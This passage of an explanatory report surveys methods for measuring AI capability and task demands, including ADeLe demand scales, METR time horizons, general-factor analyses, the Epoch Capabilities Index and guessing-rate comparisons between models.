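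Lu and colleagues instead look at one transition at a time. In many jobs, success depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website or choosing the right version of a product. An agent can be badly wrong about the rest of the site and still complete the order. They proved that if an agent does well on goals that depend only on one transition, its choices reveal that transition's probability with an error of at most

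1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

for δ below 0.5. With p = 50%, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, this is 3.7 percentage points, half of what the earlier bound allows. But the second part of the formula doesn't shrink as n grows. At n = 1,000 the new bound is 3.2 points, whereas the earlier one is 2.4. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a familiar environment but can't discover the facts about an unfamiliar one.

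### More goals require more knowledge

These results suggest that what an agent must know depends heavily on how many different things people may ask it to do. The corridor robot needs only two internal states to reach the far end. But if its owner may also ask it to stop halfway along the first arm, or to say whether a trolley of a certain length would fit, it has to find out how long the arms are, even though the corridor and the robot's body are the same.

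However, the goals must differ in relevant ways. A thousand errands that all depend on the same door require knowledge only of that door. Richens and colleagues' proof needs only n well-chosen goals for each probability, so a fairly short list of goals can require detailed knowledge if the goals are varied and long enough.

An agent must know still more to cope with changes to its environment. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt on agents that adapt to such changes. Suppose a building's warning light and siren always come on together. An agent can pursue any goal there without knowing which one triggers the other. But if someone removes the light, the agent has to know whether the light triggered the siren to predict whether the siren will still sound.

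For a household robot, this means doing any task in one kitchen requires more knowledge than making coffee there, and doing any task in any kitchen requires even more. The proofs support that ordering, but they don't give a figure for how much the robot must know in a real kitchen, where the number of states is vast and the robot sees only some of them.

### Finding the smallest agent

It is possible to prove that a small agent exists without knowing how to build it. Sakcak and colleagues describe finding the minimal system for an acting robot as an open algorithmic challenge. Jason O'Kane and Dylan Shell showed in 2017 that one version of the problem, shrinking a robot's memory system to the smallest one that gives the same answers, is NP-hard. This means no known method can solve every case efficiently as the systems get larger.

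Simply trying out small agents doesn't get far because there are too many of them. For a controller with only ten internal states, four possible observations and four possible actions, the designer has to specify the next internal state for each of 40 combinations of state and observation, and an action for each of the ten states. That allows about 10⁴⁶ different controllers. Learning methods don't try them one by one, but they aren't guaranteed to find one that works.

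The proofs also leave out the work of turning raw sensor data into useful observations, which separate programs did for the small Atari players and the lane-keeping controller. Sakcak and colleagues require guaranteed success, so their minimum may be higher than necessary when people accept occasional failures.

Richens and colleagues conclude that if a general agent must contain an accurate world model, then training the agent is at least as hard as learning that model, and possibly much harder.

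Experiments with neural networks suggest that the smallest network that can do a task may be much smaller than the smallest that developers can easily train to do it. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained image-recognition networks, removed most of the connections, and found that networks less than a fifth of the original size could match the accuracy of the full ones. But this worked only if they reset the remaining connections to their original starting values and retrained the network from there. With new random starting values, the same small networks learned more slowly and became less accurate. Frankle and Carbin therefore had to train a large network first to find a small one that trained well.

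## How is the capability that a task demands measured?

A proof can show how much memory a robot needs to go round a ring of coloured gates, but nobody can describe a nurse's or a bookkeeper's job precisely enough to prove anything about it. People have to rate the demands of such work or infer them from who succeeds and who fails at it.

### Rating jobs and machines

The best-known ratings of human work are in O*NET, a database funded by the US Department of Labor that covers more than 900 occupations. It includes 52 abilities, from understanding speech to keeping a hand steady. Trained analysts study a description of each occupation and score every ability twice, from 1 to 5 for importance and from 0 to 7 for the level the job needs. Examples mark points on the level scale. For arm and hand steadiness, lighting a candle is at about 2, threading a needle at 4 and cutting facets in a diamond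 at 6.

Importance and level can differ. Speaking is important to both lawyers and paralegals, but a lawyer who argues in court needs a higher level of it. The level score is close to a capability requirement, but it doesn't include a failure rate, and it covers a whole occupation, so many easy duties can mask a hard one. Finding a mug in a crowded cupboard is hard for a robot, but nearly every adult can do it, so there is no reason to rate it as hard on scales meant for comparing human jobs.

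In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published indicators that rate AI on five levels in each of nine areas of human ability, including language, problem solving, vision and handling objects. The lowest level covers problems that AI solved long ago, and the highest describes the full range of human performance. Experts put the AI of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every area, with language at 3 and problem solving at 2. Those ratings are now badly out of date, but the level descriptions are still useful, because someone can describe a job in the same terms and see where AI falls short. A machine's OECD level isn't directly comparable with a job's O*NET level, because a 3 means something different on each scale.

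### From a gap to a probability

An agent that is good enough for a task on average will still fail sometimes. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many school and aptitude tests, describes this with an S-shaped curve. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give a common version:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here *θ* is the agent's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* sets how steep the curve is. When ability equals difficulty, the agent succeeds half the time. If *a* is 1, it succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one level above the difficulty, 88% when it is two levels above, and 12% when it is two levels below.

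Turning the formula round gives the ability an agent needs for a success rate p:

θ = b + (1/a) × ln(p / (1 − p))

To succeed 90% of the time, the agent's ability must be 2.2/a levels above the task's difficulty. A 99% success rate requires a gap of 4.6/a levels, and 99.9% requires 6.9/a. Each tenfold cut in failures therefore requires about the same increase in ability.

Most jobs mix easy and hard tasks. The higher the success rate required, the more the ability needed depends on the hard tasks, even if they are a minority. Suppose nine in ten help desk requests are at level 2, the rest are at level 4, and a is 2. The average demand is 2.2, but an agent with an ability of 2.2 would handle only 54% of requests. It would need an ability of about 3.6 to handle 90%, 4.2 to handle 95% and 5.2 to handle 99%.

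The S-shaped curve treats more of a trait as always better, which is reasonable for ability but not for every trait that affects success. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average value, $15, but an agent that is too cautious or too reckless can fail to choose it. For such traits, they use a hill-shaped curve that is high only within an acceptable range. Combining abilities with these traits gave better predictions than using either alone, so a complete description of what a task demands would include upper limits on some traits.

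### Eighteen scales for language models

Test designers usually estimate a question's difficulty from the share of test takers who fail it. This works well for people because one year's pupils are much like the next year's. But new AI models are released every few months, and difficulty estimates based on one set of models can shift when others are tested.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each question by its content instead. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), builds on research by Tolan and colleagues, who marked whether each task in worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks needed a given ability. ADeLe also rates how much of each ability a task needs.

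Researchers have written 18 scales for rating what a task demands. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three sample questions for every level.

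A task's demand profile is the list of its levels on all the scales. For example, the Sally-Anne test asks where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It might be at level 4 for understanding other minds but at level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As must be Bs might be at level 4 for logic and level 0 for understanding other minds.

Volume has its own scale because small chances of error add up over a long question. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but the arithmetic is no more advanced. Zhou and colleagues also record the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

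The full set contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rated each question on every scale, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and agreed on consensus ratings. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 across the scales, and the lowest for any scale was 0.75.

These ratings showed that many benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also draws considerably on most of the other abilities. Some tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they can't separate a good model from a very good one. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary from one of the institutions behind the work, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another.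 The scores differ because the tests demand different amounts of reasoning.

### Reading off an ability

Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they plotted how often it succeeded at each demand level and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. At each level, they used only questions whose other demands were no higher than that level, so that a failure on a chemistry question is more likely to reflect weak chemistry than difficult algebra. A model's abilities on all 18 scales make up its ability profile.

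Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. This means that it would get about half of the questions at level 4.3 right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

The model correctly answered 62% of the nearly 3,800 questions behind this estimate, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. If someone repeated the 699 questions at level 5 five hundred times, the percentage would fall below 40%, even though the model had not changed. The share it gets right at each level would stay the same, so the curve would still cross 50% at level 4.3.

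Zhou and colleagues compare a system's ability profile with a task's demand profile in a small example. The system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and the task demands (0, 4, 1, 0), so the differences are 1, −2, 3 and 2. The system has more than enough of three abilities, and its average of 2.25 is well above the task's 1.25, but it will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low. Raising that ability to 4 would bring its chance of meeting that demand only to about half, because the scale defines ability as the demand level at which a system succeeds about half the time. To make the system reliable on the task, a developer would have to raise the ability above 4 or make the task easier.

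The example assumes that strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. This assumption is too strict for some tasks, as with the robot that makes up for a poor camera by reasoning about what a blurred object must be.

Ability profiles also show how a model's size and training affect its abilities. Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason step by step before answering, even small ones, were better at logic, arithmetic, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is less certain because only around 300 questions required it at all.

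### Predicting success on new questions

If demand levels capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using each question's 18 levels and how hard it was to answer correctly by guessing. They compared these with two kinds of predictor that used the text of the questions. One used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other was a small language model they had trained further for the purpose.

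The 2025 preprint reports two measures of a predictor's quality. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models.

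| Questions come from | Measure | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Retrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Familiar tasks | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New tasks | Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| New benchmarks | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

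On familiar tasks, the demand levels rank questions no better than the retrained language model does. But they are better calibrated and work better on unfamiliar material, and these advantages matter most to someone deciding whether to trust a model with a new job. The demand levels are also much easier to interpret.

Predictions were worse for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, with AUROC falling from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since a model that gets nearly everything right leaves few failures to learn from.

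Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. In the preprint, GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. The 88% is therefore probably the AUROC on familiar tasks, which is a measure of ranking rather than the share of correct predictions.

### Limits of the eighteen scales

ADeLe covers only text. It can rate a written question about how objects move, but not the demands of gripping a glass or finding a kitchen. It also includes few tasks in which an agent has to act and respond to what happens.

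The scales also count everything from level 5 upwards as one level, and few questions reach it. The best models tested still answered a good share of these questions correctly, and frontier models have improved a lot since. To complete each curve, Zhou and colleagues assumed that success falls to zero at level 20 and gave this assumption half the weight in the fit, so abilities above 5 depend heavily on it. Adding harder questions to the top level would also lower a strong model's measured ability, because the method would treat them like the easier ones already there. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second set of scales, from 5 to 10, for the hardest questions.

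Using GPT-4o as the rater makes it practical to rate thousands of questions, but the model may misrate questions it can't answer. Agreement with five people is only a partial check, since people and models can make the same mistakes about what makes a question hard. Successful prediction is better evidence because it depends on which questions the 15 models answered correctly. The choice of scales is also partly a human convention. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that all such lists of abilities are "culture-laden".

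Ratings on many of the scales are correlated. For example, ratings for forming new concepts correlate above 0.8 with those on two other scales. Zhou and colleagues point out that such correlations may come from the choice of benchmarks, and that someone could still write a question that rates high on one of two correlated scales and low on the other. But they found that six of the scales predict success almost as well as all 18, so the scales may measure fewer than 18 separate abilities.

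### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a task's difficulty solely by how long a skilled person takes to do it, which is in effect a version of ADeLe's volume scale. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. It doesn't measure how long the model can work, and when models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

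According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. It takes the average time of their successful attempts, using a geometric mean, and fits a curve to each AI model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and α and β are estimated from the results. This is the same S-shaped curve, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

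Horizons are much shorter when the required success rate is higher. If β is 0.6 and a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about eight hours and its 99% horizon only 12 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later increased the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, by May 2026 the tests were too easy for the strongest models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

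In November 2026, METR published a new version with longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

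### What human time misses

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person choosing work for GPT-5 would therefore need to know the kind of task as well as its length. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them at once.

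Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with time, and found that it barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The estimate of 12 minutes at 99% reliability falls within this two-to-30-minute range, so it is only a rough guide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

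The human times are uncertain. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The trend is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon.

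Developers may also train their models on tasks like those in the test. *How to game the METR plot* made this criticism of an older version of the test, in which only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most. Many of these were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, and getting one or two more of the 14 right could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

METR acknowledges in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that its original tasks were all in software or research. Time horizons have grown exponentially in other fields too, but METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. The original tasks also came with clear instructions and a program to check the answer. Most jobs have neither. People who know their workplace can also be much faster than the newcomers whom METR times.

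Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes a large difference. He compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from converting index scores into horizons, since METR had not measured these horizons directly. But METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

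The November update tests some of this messier work. In one task, METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, even though some of the same models can complete software tasks that take people a working week, and grading an argument can take far less time.

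## Is there one scale of intelligence, or many?

METR's time horizon gives each model a single number, whereas an ability profile gives it 18. A single number is enough if abilities rise and fall together, because an agent's skill at one thing then predicts its skill at the rest. Researchers have looked for this pattern among animal species, people and language models.

### Ranking animals

The psychologist Euan Macphail argued in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982) that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. He set humans apart because they have language. When a fish fails a test that a rat passes, the fish may have had trouble seeing the signals or making the movement, or may not have wanted the food. For example, the guppies in the Swedish experiments got no better at a task in which the rewarded colour kept switching, but goldfish had improved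 at a similar task under some training conditions. Macphail's claim is hard to refute because one can nearly always think of another such explanation for a failure.

In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues published one of the largest comparisons of species, a study of self-control in 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go to the end again instead of reaching for the food it could see. In the other task, the animal found food several times in one container and then watched someone move the food to another. Species differed widely, and those with larger brains in absolute terms tended to do better.

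These results count against Macphail, though an animal that has never encountered a transparent barrier may fail the cylinder task for reasons other than poor self-control. But they don't establish a single scale. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens did as well as great apes on the cylinder task, even though the apes' brains are many times larger. And when Emily Bray, MacLean and Brian Hare gave dogs several tests of self-control, dogs that did well on one did not reliably do well on the others.

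Better evidence for a common scale comes from primates. In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland counted published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 species. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many reports of the others, even after the researchers allowed for how much each species had been studied.

In *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) argue that there is no "one cognition" across the animal kingdom. They object to theories, such as the cognitive buffer hypothesis and the social brain hypothesis, in which evolution enhances cognitive skills as a package. They also think researchers favour tests on which humans do well. Apes, for instance, seldom follow a person's pointing finger to hidden food, although domesticated animals often do. Since wild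 apes compete for food, they have little reason to expect anyone to show them where it is, so their failure is weak evidence of how intelligent they are in general.

In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, Anna Dornhaus, a biologist who studies social insects, agrees that having one cognitive skill is a poor predictor of having others. Dornhaus notes that reed warblers can tell a cuckoo's egg from their own even when the difference is very slight, yet they will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own chicks. This is probably because warblers stop most cuckoos at the egg stage, so recognizing the chick would rarely have helped. Sticklebacks that live near lake bottoms navigate well by landmarks, but those in open water, which has no reliable landmarks, never evolved the skill.

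Macphail and Dornhaus both reject a ladder of animal intelligence, Macphail because he saw no differences to rank, and Dornhaus because she sees many that don't give a single order. The examples of specialised animals show that an animal can be good at one skill and poor at another, but not how often this happens, because Bräuer and colleagues deliberately collected cases that contradict the idea that skills come as a package. Even strongly correlated abilities would produce some exceptions. Dornhaus also accepts that no other species matches humans in abstract thought or language.

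### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests.

A common way to extract one is principal component analysis. The researcher first rescales every test so that its scores have the same average and spread. A computer then looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies as much as possible from one test taker to the next. Each person's weighted sum is their score on the general factor. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, this sum accounts for a share of the total variation equal to

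(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests each correlate at 0.4 with the others, the general factor explains 46% of the variance in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as the typical range for people. General factors from quite different sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with each other, and they predict how well people do at school and at work.

Researchers have found similar factors in other species. When Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks in 2003, one factor accounted for 38% of the variation. This factor describes differences between mice, so we can't use it to judge whether a mouse is cleverer than a sparrow.

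The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests that draw on overlapping skills would produce a general factor even if no single ability caused their scores to correlate. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share 25 skills on average, which gives a correlation of 25/50, or 0.5. Ten such tests would yield a general factor that accounts for about 55% of the variation in scores, well within the range found in people. Abilities may also correlate because they help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more history.

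### The general factor in language models

Language models have a stronger general factor than people do. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, found that it accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. They declined to call it general intelligence, partly because the benchmarks resembled one another more than the tests psychologists give to people do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and suggests that many of these benchmarks measure much the same thing.

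Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Part of this reflects progress over time, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at almost everything. When Krakauer compared each model's scores with those its release date would predict, the factor's share fell to 77%.

Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as some developers have concentrated on reasoning. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. But the later group contained only four models, too few to establish a trend.

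The evidence that models specialise beyond the general factor is mixed. After subtracting the factor, Krakauer found that seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, and the average correlation was −0.24. That average is weak evidence of specialisation because the factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally. Subtracting it therefore leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, and such remainders correlate at about −0.25 on average whatever the models are like. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code.

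Other studies differ on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić and Gignac's single factor with a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). It attributes such differences partly to the choice of tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all 41, so the group estimates how hard each benchmark is from the models tested on several. A model scores higher if it does well on harder benchmarks.

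In November 2026 the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record value of 174. The previous best was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 later that month.

Values on Epoch AI's index, like degrees Celsius, have no natural zero. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 174 is not 16% more capable than GPT-5. A forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that equal steps on the index may not be equal increases in capability, because the size of a step depends on the statistical model behind the index. To make a value concrete, Epoch AI converts it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

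A model can set a record on the index and still not meet the requirements of a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

The case for a single scale rests on how well benchmarks agree. Across 17 of them, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. Epoch AI cautions that comparing models released years apart inflates some of these correlations. Still, at a correlation of 0.73, a model one standard deviation above average on one benchmark has about a one in seven chance of being below average on another, if scores follow a bell curve.

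### Why scores rise together

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component, labelled general capability, accounted for about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores. A second, barely significant component separated models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from the rest. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models of the time scored highest on it.

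The article offers two explanations for the large component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

The difference matters to anyone who wants a cheap agent for one job. In the contingent world, a developer could train only the ability required for the job, while in the deep world, a developer could get a better bookkeeper only by building a model that is also better at physics. Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. But developers might also buy such data because training on one task helps with others.

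### How often models guess

Some differences between leading models hardly show up in an overall score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has its own index but also measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. It takes the questions the model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

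Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives guessing rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also answered more questions correctly than any model except Fable 5.2, so models that know more are evidently not more likely to admit ignorance.

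Carbon and Opus 5.5 make the fairest comparison, because their overall scores were almost the same, at 59 and 58. Argon's position depends on the version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 53 points for both Argon and GPT-6 Astra in September. A month later, a new version of the index with different tests put Argon at 50 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. Avoiding guesses counts for only 5% of the new index, so the gap between rates of 4% and 59% accounts for less than three points.

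In some jobs it is worth far more. Out of 100 questions in the company's test, Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong, while Argon gets 48 right and 2 wrong. The published figures for Opus 5.5 imply about 65 right and 17 wrong. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an admission of ignorance earns nothing, and the cost of a wrong answer depends on the job:

| Points lost for each wrong answer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
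|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 10 | −108 | 12 | 27 |

Opus 5.5 is the best choice for a pub quiz, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, but Argon, the weakest of the three overall, is the best choice where a mistake does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. Guessing is partly a habit, though, and instructions to admit uncertainty might change how often a model guesses.

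### A formula for universal intelligence

The order of the three models changes because the table gives wrong answers different weights. Any single measure of intelligence has to weight different kinds of success somehow, even one that covers every possible task. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, proposed such a measure:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could generate and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) measures how complicated the environment is by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer counts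 for about a thousandth as much.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments for the same reason that people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the next, and most people would consider that a worse guess. The chess computer Deep Blue would have a very low Υ, their measure of intelligence, because it can do nothing in other environments. In almost every environment, a crude program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one would beat an agent that acts at random.

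Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The weights also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the language could change how agents rank, but expected this to matter little for highly intelligent ones. In 2015, however, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, there is a language, though a contrived one, that gives the agent almost the highest possible score.

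When an agent's overall score is a weighted average of its scores in different environments, the choice of weights can change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose a specialist scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while an all-rounder scores 0.5 in both. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the specialist gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 and the all-rounder gets 0.5. If the weights are swapped, the specialist gets 0.34 and the all-rounder still gets 0.5. The specialist ranks higher whenever the first environment has more than three-sevenths of the weight. An agent ranks at least as high as its rival under every weighting only if it does at least as well in every environment.

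### No free lunch

Giving every problem the same weight makes all agents equal. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem for programs that search for the best option in a finite set. If all possible problems are equally likely, any two programs do equally well on average, as long as neither tries the same option twice. Wolpert had published a similar result for learning the year before.

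For example, suppose an agent sees two lights, each red or green, and has to predict the colour of a third. The three lights can form eight sequences. An agent that always expects the second colour to repeat is right in four of them, and so is an agent that always expects it to change. Every other rule is also right in four, because red follows each pair of colours in one sequence and green in another.

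The theorem appears to rule out general intelligence because it assumes that all problems are equally likely, which leaves almost no patterns to find. Fewer than one in a million of all possible sequences of 100 lights could come from a program shorter than 80 bits. The rest are close to random, so experience doesn't help predict them. Real environments are much more regular. If the next light has the same colour as the last one 90% of the time, an agent that expects repetition is right 90% of the time, and one that expects a change is right 10% of the time.

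The theorem therefore rules out an agent that does better than others averaged over every conceivable world, but it allows one that does better at nearly every task in the actual world. The more regularities tasks share, the broader an agent's abilities can be. A model that has learned English grammar can use it to write letters and summarise contracts, but not to judge how hard to grip a glass.

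### Rising together and being needed together

A general factor describes how abilities vary together across a group of agents, so it doesn't show which abilities a task requires. Scores in mathematics and law may rise together across language models because developers train each new model on both, but a company that wants invoices sorted by date needs neither skill. Strong correlations do let a buyer draw up a shortlist from an overall score. The cheapest available model that can do one hard task will often be good at many others, but that doesn't mean the job requires those other abilities.

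An agent that lacks some of the abilities that usually occur together is better evidence of what a task requires. People who play chess well can also talk and recognise faces, so observing them can't show whether chess requires those abilities. Deep Blue showed that it doesn't, because it played well without them. A job may also need abilities that don't improve together. Someone answering patients' questions about medicines has to know a lot and also admit when they don't know, and a model near the top of every index may do only the first.

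A general factor also misses any ability that all members of a group have to the same degree, because it is calculated from correlations, which depend on differences between members. Almost everyone can find a mug in a cupboard equally well, so this ability contributes almost nothing to the general factor in people, although a household robot needs it.

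## How much of today's AI work needs a top model?

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. A frontier model's tokens can cost many times as much as a small model's, so customers have to decide how much capability to buy. The decision depends partly on what people ask for and how often a cheaper model handles those requests correctly.

### A million questions for small models

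*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, November 2025, since revised) tested more than 20 small models on about a million questions. Half were prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT. Most of the rest came from a collection of reasoning problems, largely in science, mathematics and computing. Two smaller sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU Pro and SuperGPQA, tested knowledge of many fields.

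The best single small model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, handled 71.3% of the questions, up from 48.7% for the best small model of 2024 and 23.2% for the best of 2023. Choosing the best small model for each question raised the share to 88.7%.

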